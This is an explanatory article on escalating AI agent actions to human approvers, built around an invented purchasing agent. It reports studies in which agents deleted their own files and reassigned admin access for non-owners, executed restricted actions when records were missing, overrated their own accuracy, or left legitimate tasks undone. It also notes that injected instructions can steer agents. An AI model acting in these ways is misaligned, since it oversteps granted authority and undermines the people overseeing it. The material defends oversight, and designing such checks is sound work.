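# Escalating AI agent actions to human approvers: when to escalate, whom to ask, and how to keep approvals tamper-resistant

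## What escalation is and what an approval system consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it send email, change records or spend money on someone's behalf. The people who deploy an agent normally limit its authority, and eventually it attempts something beyond that limit. Escalation means suspending such an action and sending it to a person who can authorise it. The alternative is to refuse the action. An approval system consists of the software and people that choose between escalation and refusal, send escalated requests to the right person and carry out that person's decision.

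Suppose a manufacturing company runs a purchasing agent that orders routine supplies by itself. The agent tries to order three pumps for $45,000, which is more than it is allowed to spend without human approval. The approval system has to find someone at the company with the authority to approve the order, show it to them, and get an answer. If they approve, the system also has to make sure that the order that goes out is the one they approved, and that it goes out only once.

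### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a set of inputs, and the model writes out a request to use one. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which produces its next request.

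One common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather lookup: the request contains the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, New York, and the reply is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The purchasing agent's order, stripped to its essentials, has the same shape:

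```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Harlow Pumps",
      "item": "replacement pump",
      "quantity": 3,
      "total": 45000,
      "currency": "USD"
    }
  }
}
```

At this point the company has bought nothing. The order is only text until another program sends it to the supplier, and an approval system acts before that happens.

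### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest control is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ask before it places a large order. *NOMOS* (2026), a preprint on turning written policies into automatic checks, describes this arrangement, in which the policy is in the model's prompt and compliance depends on the model's own reasoning. But the model also reads suppliers' emails, web pages and retrieved documents, any of which may contain text that looks like instructions. *Agenra* (2026), another preprint, therefore aims to block a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it. In its design, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals.

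The check must also disregard what the agent claims. The gate in *NOMOS* uses only facts from real tool results and from the user. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), also a preprint, applies the same rule to the call itself, so a line reading "approved by finance" in the arguments of the pump order would not count as approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a preprint survey, states the general principle that information can inform a decision without granting authority. For example, a trusted directory can supply Harlow Pumps' correct address, but it cannot approve the purchase. Similarly, having `place_order` in its list of tools does not entitle the agent to place every order it can write.

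One weakness of an outside check is that it has no judgement. *NOMOS* warns that such a layer executes a faulty rule exactly as written, and *Agenra* concedes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. A model might at least detect that an order looks odd, which is a reason to keep the instruction in the prompt as well. But the prompt instruction is not enough on its own, because the limit has to hold even when the model gets it wrong.

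The check works only if every consequential call passes through it, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. This is hard to achieve because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, one action by an agent may set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. In the pump case, the company's ordering software should refuse any order that has not come through the check. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft's announcement of its own design, compares such a component to the kernel of an operating system, which ordinary programs must go through to reach the disk or the network.

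### One call from proposal to release

The governing system is the software that checks each call against policy, routes requests and records decisions. It begins by writing the call down as an action descriptor, a complete and standardised description of the tool, arguments, target, requester and context. In the preprint *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy engine evaluates its rules against a descriptor of this kind, after which the monitor either releases the action to the tool or holds it back and returns an explanation. Those are two outcomes, and escalation adds a third. *Mandato* (2026), again a preprint, gives the three-way rule in a compact form. A "grant" here is a piece of authority that someone has signed over to the agent in advance:

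- Permit the call if an admissible grant covers it and carries the setting "auto".
- Escalate the call if an admissible grant covers it and carries the setting "confirm".
- Deny the call in every other case.

A grant is admissible only if, among other tests, the signatures behind it verify, the tool matches, the arguments meet every condition in the grant and its quota is not used up. The call is denied if the tool is unknown, the grant has expired or a signature can't be verified. If the rule is applied from top to bottom, a call covered by one grant with "auto" runs even if another grant covers it with "confirm", so whoever writes the grants has to watch for overlaps.

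When the agent asks to order the three pumps, the governing system checks the authority table, the versioned record of who may authorise what and up to which limits. The agent may not place this order alone, but a manager may approve it, so the system escalates it. If the agent had asked to delete the supplier ledger, the system would have refused, because the company has given nobody the right to approve that.

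The call must now wait where the agent cannot alter it. In the preprint *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the complete call, including every parameter, then notifies the approver and suspends execution. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other tasks or tell the user that the order is pending. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the saved copy, so the agent cannot restate the order. If the approver declines, the agent receives a structured denial with the approver's reason.

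Writers differ on who may receive an escalated decision. Tallam's preprint *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows escalation to a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Song, reserves the term for escalation to an accountable human. That narrower sense is the useful one when someone must later account for the spending. Song also distinguishes escalation from abstaining, which an agent does when the evidence it needs is missing, and from asking for clarification, which it does when the request is ambiguous. If the purchasing agent does not know whether the plant wants two pumps or three, it should ask the plant, because a director's approval would not resolve the ambiguity.

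The manager reads the order on an approval card, the screen that displays the action and takes the answer. That answer goes to the enforcement point, the component that releases or blocks the action immediately before it takes effect. Tallam calls this moment "action commit" and describes it as the last point at which blocking needs no compensation afterwards. Until then, stopping the order only means discarding some text, but afterwards somebody has to ring Harlow Pumps and ask to cancel. The enforcement point must check that the order about to run matches the one the manager approved, and that the approval still stands. Zhou and Zhang note that an approval can stop being valid before a delayed action runs, for example if a contact changes or someone withdraws consent while the message is in a queue.

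### Approval, monitoring and review

People often use "human oversight" for three activities that happen at different times. Approval happens before the action. According to the preprint *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), it is the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. Monitoring happens while the agent works and can raise an alarm in time to stop the next action, though perhaps not the current one. Review happens afterwards, using the records.

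In practice, the boundary between notification and approval blurs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length preprint, proposes three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run immediately and are logged. For medium-risk actions, the user is notified and has a short time to cancel, 30 seconds in the example. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for an explicit answer. The medium-risk tier looks like a light form of approval, but the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. If the manager is in a meeting when the pump order arrives, the agent will buy the pumps unless the order is in the high-risk tier.

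Approval can still be useful after an agent has acted. *Mandato* provides for ratification, in which the person who gave the agent its authority retroactively approves a logged action. The system adds a signed entry to the log and leaves the earlier entries unchanged. Ratification can change the action's legal standing, but it cannot reverse a payment.

### Older practices behind the design

Banks have long used maker-checker rules, under which one employee enters a payment and a different employee must release it. Computer security has a related principle, separation of privilege, which Tallam lists among the classical design principles of Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies also set signing limits, so that a supervisor can commit the firm to small purchases, a department head to larger ones, and the board to the largest. The purchasing agent is a maker with a low signing limit, and escalation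 means finding a checker whose limit is high enough.

The analogy fails in one important way, because a bank's checker reads the payment from the bank's own screen, whereas an agent often writes its own approval request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a preprint by staff of the company Sports Vision AI, points out that the person then approves a description rather than the action itself.

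Step-up authentication is part of the remedy. A bank that uses it asks for extra proof of identity only when a transaction is risky. For remote payments, European rules also require the code that the payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues derive a test for agents from this history. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent controls fails the first condition. A one-time code that isn't tied to a specific order fails the second, even if it arrives on the manager's own phone.

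### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

Approval steps are already widespread. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval at run time. The current Model Context Protocol specification, the common standard, recommends ("SHOULD") that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking, so the quality of the approval step depends on whoever builds it.

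*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, describes two relevant failures, as summarised by Kodathala and colleagues. In one, an agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access at the request of someone who was not its owner. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was also not the owner. The second case is more instructive because an approval step existed and operated, but it did not check whether the person answering was authorised to do so, using a record the agent could not influence. The researchers were deliberately probing these agents, so the cases show that such failures occur but not how often.

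Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software in which agents execute. From reading the interfaces, they concluded that none produced an approval record that a third party could verify. They could measure whether the call that ran matched the approved one in eight runtimes, and in four of those the two could differ. The team was promoting its own reference design, but it has published its code and data for others to check.

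On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the agencies want humans to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and want all agent operations monitored.

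### What an approval must get right, and the tools for it

An approval must come from an entitled person, concern the actual action, be current, and be backed by proof of who decided. Ensuring that the approver is entitled mainly requires keeping a correct authority table and consulting it. The other three requirements depend on a few cryptographic tools. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, gives the standard definitions of these tools.

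A **digest** ties an approval to the actual action. It is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. A toy hash function could multiply each digit of the price by its position and add the results. Then 45000 gives 4×1 + 5×2 = 14, while 54000 gives 13, so the sum detects the swapped digits. But 60020 also gives 14, and a system that compared only these sums would accept a $60,020 order in place of the approved one. Real hash functions must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. *The Claws in Plain Sight* applies the widely used SHA-256 to the complete call, so changing any argument voids the confirmation.

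Proof of who decided can take two forms, which differ in what an outsider can conclude. With a **message authentication code**, the approver's phone and the governing system use a shared secret to compute a check value for each message, so the system can check that the message is genuine and unaltered. But if the manager denies six months later that she approved the pumps, an auditor cannot tell whether her phone or the server made the value, because both held the secret. With a **digital signature**, the approver signs the message with a private key that only she can use, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. NIST accordingly says that signatures support non-repudiation, which is protection against a person's false denial, and that message authentication codes do not provide it. Signatures do not guarantee non-repudiation, since they prove that the manager's key signed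 the message but not what she saw at the time.

NIST also notes that a signature gives no protection against replay, the reuse of an old message. If the manager approves the pumps on Monday and the agent submits an identical order on Thursday, the digest is the same and Monday's signature still verifies. A **nonce**, a value that never repeats under the same key, prevents this. It can be predictable, so a simple counter can serve. Each request carries its own nonce inside the signed message, and the governing system records which nonces it has used, so Monday's approval no longer matches Thursday's order. The approval also needs an expiry time, because an approval left unused for a month still has an unused nonce.

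Any of these checks can fail because a server is unreachable or a lookup times out. A system **fails closed** if it blocks the action whenever that happens. In Song's example, a system that publishes product reviews leaves a submission pending when it cannot reach the policy service. Song also warns against treating a failed lookup as a negative finding. If the purchasing system checks whether anyone has revoked the manager's authority and gets no reply, someone may still have revoked it. The system should hold the pump order until it gets an answer, even though the same outage will delay some orders that nobody would have objected to.

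## Setting limits and choosing between execution, escalation and refusal

Before the governing system can decide anything about the pump order, somebody at the company has to write down who may spend what. The invented company's authority table looks like this:

| Who | May authorise | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Orders up to $5,000 | Approved suppliers only, and no more than $15,000 in any 30 days |
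| Purchasing manager | Orders up to $20,000 | Any supplier in the company's register |
| Finance director | Orders up to $100,000 | Any supplier in the company's register |
| Two officers together | Orders above $100,000 | Both approve the same order |
| Nobody | Deleting the supplier ledger | No exceptions |

Harlow Pumps is an approved supplier, so the amount is the only obstacle. The account above didn't specify which manager approved the pumps. Under the limits in the table, $45,000 is too much for the purchasing manager, so the order has to go to the finance director.

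For orders above $100,000, the company must also define what it means for two officers to approve "together". *Provable Compliance* (2026), a preprint on evidence for payment decisions, describes a system that doesn't release a payment file requiring two approvers until both approvals refer to the same digest. Without this check, one officer might approve a $120,000 order and the other a revised version for $150,000, and the system would count two approvals for an order that only one of them had seen.

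Each row needs a version number and an effective date, because the right response to a request can depend on which limit is in force. In one task from *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a preprint that tests agents on office tasks, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. In one version of the task the notice is already in force, and in the other it takes effect later, so the agent should approve the payment only in the second version.

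### Sorting the requests the agent may not carry out alone

When an agent is not allowed to take an action on its own, the governing system has to establish why, because the reason determines what happens next.

If the agent lacks the authority for an action but a person has it, the request goes to that person. If nobody at the company may authorise the action, the system refuses it without showing an approval card. The system also refuses malformed requests and requests whose signatures do not verify. Sending these to the finance director would add nothing, because she cannot check a signature any better than the software can. A request that lacks information goes back to whoever asked for the purchase. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a store-management system that works this way. If "downtown branch" matches two stores, the tool returns a request to choose between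 them instead of an error.

Tallam separates refusal from escalation by distinguishing capabilities from constraints. A capability is the right to perform a kind of operation, such as placing orders, and a constraint is a condition on its use, such as the $5,000 ceiling. If the agent lacks the capability, the system stops the action indefinitely. If the agent has the capability but the action breaks a constraint, the system may, under the policy, escalate, pause, narrow the agent's permissions or modify the action's arguments. Modification works for Tallam's own example, in which the system replaces a sensitive identifier with a token before passing it to the tool. It works poorly for an order over the ceiling when each pump costs $15,000, because an order reduced to $5,000 would not cover even one pump.

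Applied to the purchasing agent, these distinctions give the following results:

| What the agent attempts | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order filters for $1,200 from an approved supplier | Execute | Within the agent's limits |
| Order three pumps for $45,000 from Harlow Pumps | Escalate to the finance director | Above the manager's $20,000 |
| Order gaskets for $900 from a registered supplier that is not on the approved list | Escalate to the purchasing manager | The agent may use approved suppliers only |
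| Order a compressor for $140,000 | Escalate to two officers | Above the finance director's $100,000 |
| Order valves for $4,000 after spending $13,000 in the past 30 days | Escalate to the purchasing manager | The total would reach $17,000 |
| Delete the supplier ledger | Refuse | Nobody may authorise it |
| Raise its own limit to $50,000 | Refuse | Only the owner of the authority table may change it, and not through an agent's request |
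| Place an order with a total of −$500 | Refuse and return the error | Malformed |
| Place a $3,000 order under a delegation whose signature does not verify | Refuse | Nothing shows that anyone gave the agent this authority |
| Order "the usual pumps" without a quantity | Ask the plant | An approver could not supply the missing fact |

The governing system should do this sorting itself, because a model may not stop when evidence is missing. Zhao and Lin removed the enforcement check from their test systems, so that prohibited actions could succeed, and ran six models on 27 matched tasks. The models carried out the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed they had no permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. Four privacy tasks account for 61 of the 100 executions with missing records. Without those tasks, the gap between the two rates shrinks to 1.8 percentage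 points, which could be chance, so the finding may not extend to every kind of task. Caution also had a downside, as the two safest models in the main benchmark left 11.6% and 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished.

### Mandato's decision function

The decision function in *Mandato* follows the three-way rule described above. It permits calls under an "auto" grant, escalates calls under a "confirm" grant, and denies everything else. The grants are listed in a signed document called a mandate, and each has an oversight class of "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". The evaluation doesn't use a language model, so the same call against the same mandates and quota counts always produces the same decision.

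The company would need two grants for `place_order`. The "auto" grant requires an approved supplier and a total of at most $5,000, while the "confirm" grant covers orders of any size from registered suppliers. The pump order exceeds the "auto" limit but satisfies the "confirm" grant, so the result is ESCALATE. Without the "confirm" grant, the result would be DENY, even if the finance director were willing to approve the order. The "confirm" grant should start at zero, not at $5,000, because the "auto" grant no longer applies once the agent has used up its quota, and a $4,000 order can then reach a person only through the "confirm" grant.

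The function searches for a grant that allows the call, so as published, a grant with class "forbid" does not stop a call that an "auto" grant also covers. *AESP* (2026), a preprint protocol for agents' spending, combines permissions in a similar way by design, giving an agent with several active policies everything that any of them permits. Prohibitions therefore need a separate check that runs first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate in which deny rules have absolute priority and the system consults its allow rules only afterwards.

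An agent can also delegate, as when the purchasing agent hands some of its orders to a second agent. *Mandato* accepts the new mandate only if it is no broader than the parent mandate. Its grants must be a subset of the parent's, it must keep all the parent's conditions, and it must not outlast the parent. It also cannot change "confirm" to "auto". Tallam has the same rule and computes the result as an intersection, so an agent can use only unexpired capabilities that every link in the delegation chain holds. If the purchasing manager set up the agent, she could not have given it a $45,000 limit, because her own is $20,000.

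The finance director's approval is compatible with this rule. She authorises only the pump order, under her own limit, and the agent's limit stays the same.

### Exceptions and ratification

*Mandato* refuses any request that no grant covers, whereas Huang and Zhou's gate sends a person every request that neither a deny rule nor an allow rule covers. If an agent works out that leasing pumps would cost less than buying them and calls a leasing tool that no grant or rule covers, *Mandato* blocks the call, while the gate sends it to a person for approval.

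Nobody can foresee every legitimate action, and refusing an unforeseen one might lose the company a good lease. Asking a human could avoid that, but the system has to know whom to ask. Huang and Zhou's example is Claude Code, a programming assistant whose user often owns the files at stake and can decide almost everything, so it can ask that user. The company's authority table names no approver for leases, so its system would have to guess, and the purchasing manager might sign a commitment she has no right to make. Asking about every unforeseen call would also add to the approvers' workload.

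For a company, then, refusal is the better default, provided that people can change the rules. The system can report the blocked lease to the owner of the authority table, who may add a row that names an approver for leases. The agent can then try again. This takes longer than pressing "approve", but the new row will also govern later leases, so it deserves more thought than a single decision. *AESP* requires a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, with biometric confirmation for some changes. The evaluation plan for *Mandato* includes counting the permissions that organisations need but cannot express in its rule language. Mandato is still being built, so there is no evidence yet on how often its strict default would block legitimate work.

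Sometimes an action that needed approval has already gone through. For example, a typing error in the authority table might set the agent's limit at $50,000 and let the pump order go out unapproved. If the finance director then ratifies the order, her signed entry may settle whether the company is bound by its contract with Harlow Pumps, and it shows an auditor who accepted the purchase and when. *Mandato* models its mandates on the civil-law contract of that name but describes this legal reading as not settled doctrine.

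If she refuses, the order stands until the company can undo it, a step Tallam calls compensation. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The architecture therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones.

The company should also require the same authority to ratify an action as to approve it. The purchasing manager could not have approved the $45,000 order, so she should not be able to ratify it. Ratified amounts should still count towards any spending total.

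### Who computes the triggers

An order may need human review for reasons other than its price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions but keeps human review for high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence ones. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly sorts actions by impact and reversibility. It recommends enforcing the resulting tiers as policy at the gateway that calls pass through, so that enforcement doesn't depend on anyone consulting a document.

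The source of each value matters as much as the choice of triggers, because the check has to disregard what the agent claims.

| Trigger | Who should compute it | From what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The governing system | The order the supplier will receive | Misses harm that has no price |
| Irreversibility | The tool's owner, in advance | Whether a working way to undo the action exists | May differ from call to call |
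| New recipient | The governing system | The supplier register | One supplier may appear under two names |
| Model confidence | The model, or a system that tracks its past results | The model's own estimate, or its record | Often badly calibrated |

The preprint *TrustBound* (2026) proposes that the payment service read facts such as the amount from the authenticated checkout and never from data supplied alongside it. If a signed checkout for $200 arrives with a separate statement that the price is $1, the service rejects the payment.

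A limit on payment amounts also needs a rule about who can be paid. *APort Vault* (2026), a preprint benchmark for payment controls, tests several levels of authority. At the loosest level, an agent may pay up to $50,000 to anyone, so the benchmark counts every executed transfer as permitted. A stricter level caps payments at $2,500 and names three recipients.

Model confidence is the least reliable of these triggers. The preprint *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on scenarios taken from real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The preprint inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their inferred self-estimates averaged between 76% and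 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to act only above about 91%. Training corrected this almost completely in one model, as long as the prompt supplied an accuracy figure. Without that figure, the trained model made the right choice only about 84% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the tasks were yes-or-no predictions, not purchases, so a company has to measure how the model it deploys behaves.

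In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose relying more heavily on the model. In their design, the agent reasons through the organisation's rules before each consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. They argue that people follow internalised rules more dependably than rules enforced by others. But they concede that a model does not internalise rules as a person does, that it may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that manipulated text can mislead it. It makes sense to let the agent escalate when it has doubts, even if no rule requires it, but it should never skip a required escalation because it is confident.

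### Attaching rules to effects

A rule about an action's effect, such as requiring approval for anything that "commits more than $5,000 of company money", works better than a list of tool names. The list is the simplest policy, in which `search_catalogue` runs freely and `place_order` needs approval. But it treats an order for a box of gloves the same as an order for three industrial pumps, and it misses orders placed through a more general tool that isn't on the list. The effect rule covers both tools if the enforcement point stands in front of the ordering system.

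Pan and Hou calculate risk separately for each call. Every tool has a base level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The system adds a level for each of these features:

- The call affects more than 10 records.
- It reaches into a different brand's data.
- It overwrites published content.
- It processes a batch of more than five items.
- There is no way to undo it.

It subtracts one level if the call affects exactly one record and another if it stays within the user's own store. A final level of 2 or more requires approval. Overlapping factors make such a score hard to predict. According to the preprint, creating one ticket is low-risk and creating fifty is medium-risk. But by its own list, creating fifty seems to trigger two additions, one for the number of records and one for the batch, which would make the call high-risk and require approval.

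The subtractions are a more serious problem. For example, a call that nobody can undo raises a tool with base level 2 to level 3, but if the call affects one record in the user's own store, the level falls to 1. On the formula alone, the call then runs without approval. The pump order is similar because it is a single order for a single plant. A score can help to rank requests, but a spending limit should be a separate condition that no subtraction can offset. Pan and Hou's system treats the boundary between customer organisations this way, blocking any call across it whatever the score.

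They report 23 needless escalations among 1,247 calls (1.84%) over four weeks in their own production system. They also give an average escalation rate of 18.3%, which would mean about 228 escalations, so roughly one in ten was needless. Neither rate includes calls that ran when they should have waited.

An action's effect can also change after the check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance, where a manager must see any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The system passes an account with $210,000 in losses, but a later document adds a $75,000 claim and nothing checks the new total of $285,000. Similarly, an order could pass at $4,900 and then gain $400 in freight charges. The enforcement point should therefore apply the limit again to the final total, immediately before release.

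### When a review is worth its cost

A cost comparison can help the company to set the agent's limit and to pick out orders within it that deserve review. Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors that the approver catches, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average through the errors that the approver misses. Escalation is cheaper when

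```
p × L × d > c
```

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for when a person should check data that software has read from a document.

Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses its full value, the approver catches 70% of errors and a review costs $20. For the pumps, a review saves an expected 0.01 × $45,000 × 0.7 = $315, well above its cost. For a $200 order it saves $1.40, so it would cost $18.60 more than it saves. A review breaks even on an order of about $2,857. That is below the agent's $5,000 limit, so on these figures the company should either lower the limit or send some of the larger permitted orders to the manager.

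These inputs are hard to estimate. The preprint *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an approver whose reliability declines as requests accumulate, so escalating more orders reduces d. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that unreviewed errors can spread into later actions. In its example, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review. By the simple comparison, no action is worth reviewing, but when the calculation includes the spread of errors, reviewing about a fifth of all actions is best. The formula also ignores delays and the good orders that an approver wrongly rejects.

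Even with accurate inputs, the cost rule could not replace limits on authority. Suppose that after a good year, the company estimates that only one order in 2,000 is wrong. The expected saving from reviewing the pump order falls to 0.0005 × $45,000 × 0.7 = $15.75, which is less than the $20 review. The rule would let the agent buy the pumps alone, although nobody at the company had decided to trust it with $45,000. The estimate describes ordinary orders and may be badly wrong for one prompted by a forged email. An average also does not reflect whether the company could survive a single very large loss, and the formula does not determine who is entitled to commit the company's money.

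Using the agent's own confidence would not fix the cost rule. For the pump order, with the original values of d and c, the rule permits execution only if the chance of an error is below about 1 in 1,575. Models that misjudge their accuracy by tens of percentage points, as several did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, cannot estimate the chance of an error that precisely. The company should apply the authority table first and use the cost rule only to add reviews. A $4,500 order might then go to the manager even though the agent may place it, but a $45,000 order would always go to the finance director.

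### Limits on the running total

A limit on each purchase does not limit total spending. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. This can happen without any intent to evade the limits. Checking each purchase separately cannot detect the excess, so the system must also check the running total.

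The pump order could be split into nine payments of $5,000, perhaps because the supplier invoices in instalments, and each payment would be within the agent's limit per order. *APEX* (2026), a preprint on agents' payments, describes the basic remedy of blocking any request that would take the day's spending over the daily budget. The invented company instead sets a 30-day limit of $15,000 and escalates requests that would exceed it. If the agent has spent nothing else, the first three instalments go through and the fourth goes to a person. An additional limit of $5,000 per supplier in any seven days would stop the second instalment if it came within a week of the first, but it would also send more routine repeat orders to the manager.

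The running total of related orders must also determine who approves each instalment. The fourth brings the total to $20,000, which the purchasing manager may still approve. The fifth brings it to $25,000 and needs the finance director's approval. If the system checked only the $5,000 instalment, the manager could approve all six remaining instalments, starting with the fourth, and a total of $45,000 would go out without the finance director's approval.

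The spending limit should apply to a rolling 30-day window, so that orders placed on 31 October still count on 1 November. If the limit reset each calendar month, the agent could spend $15,000 on 31 October and another $15,000 the next day.

A spending limit can fail when orders arrive together. If an agent has $5,000 left and submits two $4,000 orders at once, both pass if the system checks each against the old total. *Provable Compliance*, whose example agent has limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, reserves the amount before paying. The ledger in *TrustBound* makes such reservations atomically, so it checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. The second order is then checked against the remaining $1,000. *AESP* keeps the reservation in place after a signed transaction leaves the signing component, because the agent could still send that transaction.

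The total is correct only if the system knows which orders belong together. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts produce the wrong sum, as would happen if Harlow Pumps had two supplier numbers. Delegation can also let spending exceed the limit. If the purchasing agent passes its $15,000 allowance to three other agents, each stays within the parent's limit, but together they could spend $45,000, so they need to draw on one shared counter. *Mandato* lists the interaction between quotas and delegation among its open design points.

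The system must also have a rule for when the total is unavailable. One of the tasks that Zhao and Lin tested depended on a cumulative count of records sent across a border. Models carried out the restricted action in 2 of 18 runs when the evidence was available and permission was lacking, but in 26 of 36 runs when the deciding evidence was missing. If the purchasing system cannot read the agent's 30-day total, the enforcement point should fail closed, even for a $200 order.

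## Ordering the approvers and handling silence, absence and disagreement

The authority table allows the finance director to approve the pump order, but it doesn't cover what happens if she is on holiday, owns shares in Harlow Pumps or never answers. The company should write rules for these cases before the first request arrives, because once an order is waiting, the person who wants it has a reason to look for the easiest approver.

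### Selecting the approver

For each action that needs a person's approval, the governing system can follow this procedure:

1. Compute the authority required by checking the action against every rule that applies and keeping the strictest result.
2. Exclude the requester and anyone with a conflict of interest.
3. Choose the lowest approver whose authority is sufficient.
4. Suspend the action, saving the complete call where the agent cannot alter it.
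5. Notify the approver and start the clock.
6. If she approves, pass her answer to the enforcement point. If she refuses, stop. If she doesn't answer in time, try her deputy and then the next approver up, and stop when nobody is left.

The system computes the approval requirement before it checks who is available, so a shortage of available approvers cannot lower it. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, likewise uses an action's risk to set the required assurance before the action proceeds.

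An action can match several rules. If Harlow Pumps were registered but not approved, the supplier rule would require the purchasing manager's approval and the spending rule would require the finance director's, so the order should go to the director. The preprint *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies only the highest-priority approval policy when several match. If a company using such a system gave its supplier rule a higher priority than its spending rule, the $45,000 order would go to the manager. The company therefore has to give higher priority to rules that require more senior approvers.

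*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, forbids the initiator of an action from approving it. When an agent acts for someone, that person counts as an initiator too. If the finance director asked for the pumps, she cannot approve them, and the request moves up to two officers. But their row in the authority table covers only orders above $100,000, so the system would find no one to approve the pumps. The company should reword the row so that two officers may approve any order.

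If the list of approvers is empty, the system must block the action. In Splunk's security automation product, an action on an asset with no assigned approvers runs immediately. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a safer default, which is to deny an action that needs approval if nobody has configured a way to obtain it.

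The most junior approver with enough authority usually knows the most about the purchase, and asking her spares more senior staff. TYPO3's *An approver may only release a write they could run*, a design record for a content management system, uses a different test of authority. It requires the approver to have permission to perform every change she approves, so that she cannot give the agent a right she lacks. That test would be awkward for purchasing, since a finance director may have no account in the ordering software. The authority table should therefore record the right to approve separately from the right to operate the tool.

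### Three shapes of route

The procedure above sends a request straight to the first person with enough authority. A company could instead collect signatures from every level up to that person, or require a quorum, meaning any k out of n entitled people. For the pump order, the three routes look like this:

| Route | Who must approve the $45,000 order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First sufficient approver | The finance director | One mistaken approval is enough |
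| Every level | The purchasing manager, then the finance director | Either can hold up the order |
| Quorum of two out of three | Any two of the finance director, the treasurer and the operations director | Two senior people must read every such order |

If every level must sign, the director benefits from the manager's knowledge of pumps and prices. But the waiting times add up, and the manager and director may each assume that the other checked the details. The company can get most of the benefit by asking the manager for a comment, which the director sees but doesn't have to wait for.

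Before it could use the quorum, the company would have to give the treasurer and the operations director limits of at least $45,000 each, because limits do not add up across people. Two managers who may each approve $20,000 cannot together approve $40,000, because neither has the authority to judge a purchase of that size.

Approvals count towards a quorum only if their digests match, as in the two-officer rule above. The August version of the receipts draft, Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), also includes a shared authorisation instance in what each approver signs, with a separate nonce for each signature. This lets the system distinguish two people's approvals of one order from one person's approval counted twice.

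The authority table should state how many approvals are required, because a list of names in a configuration file does not show this. In Microsoft's tutorial, a transfer rule names two groups of approvers, but one approval releases the transfer. In Splunk's product, every approver on the list must agree. Another Microsoft example specifies that two approvals are needed within 30 minutes before an agent deletes a user record.

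### What extra approvers buy

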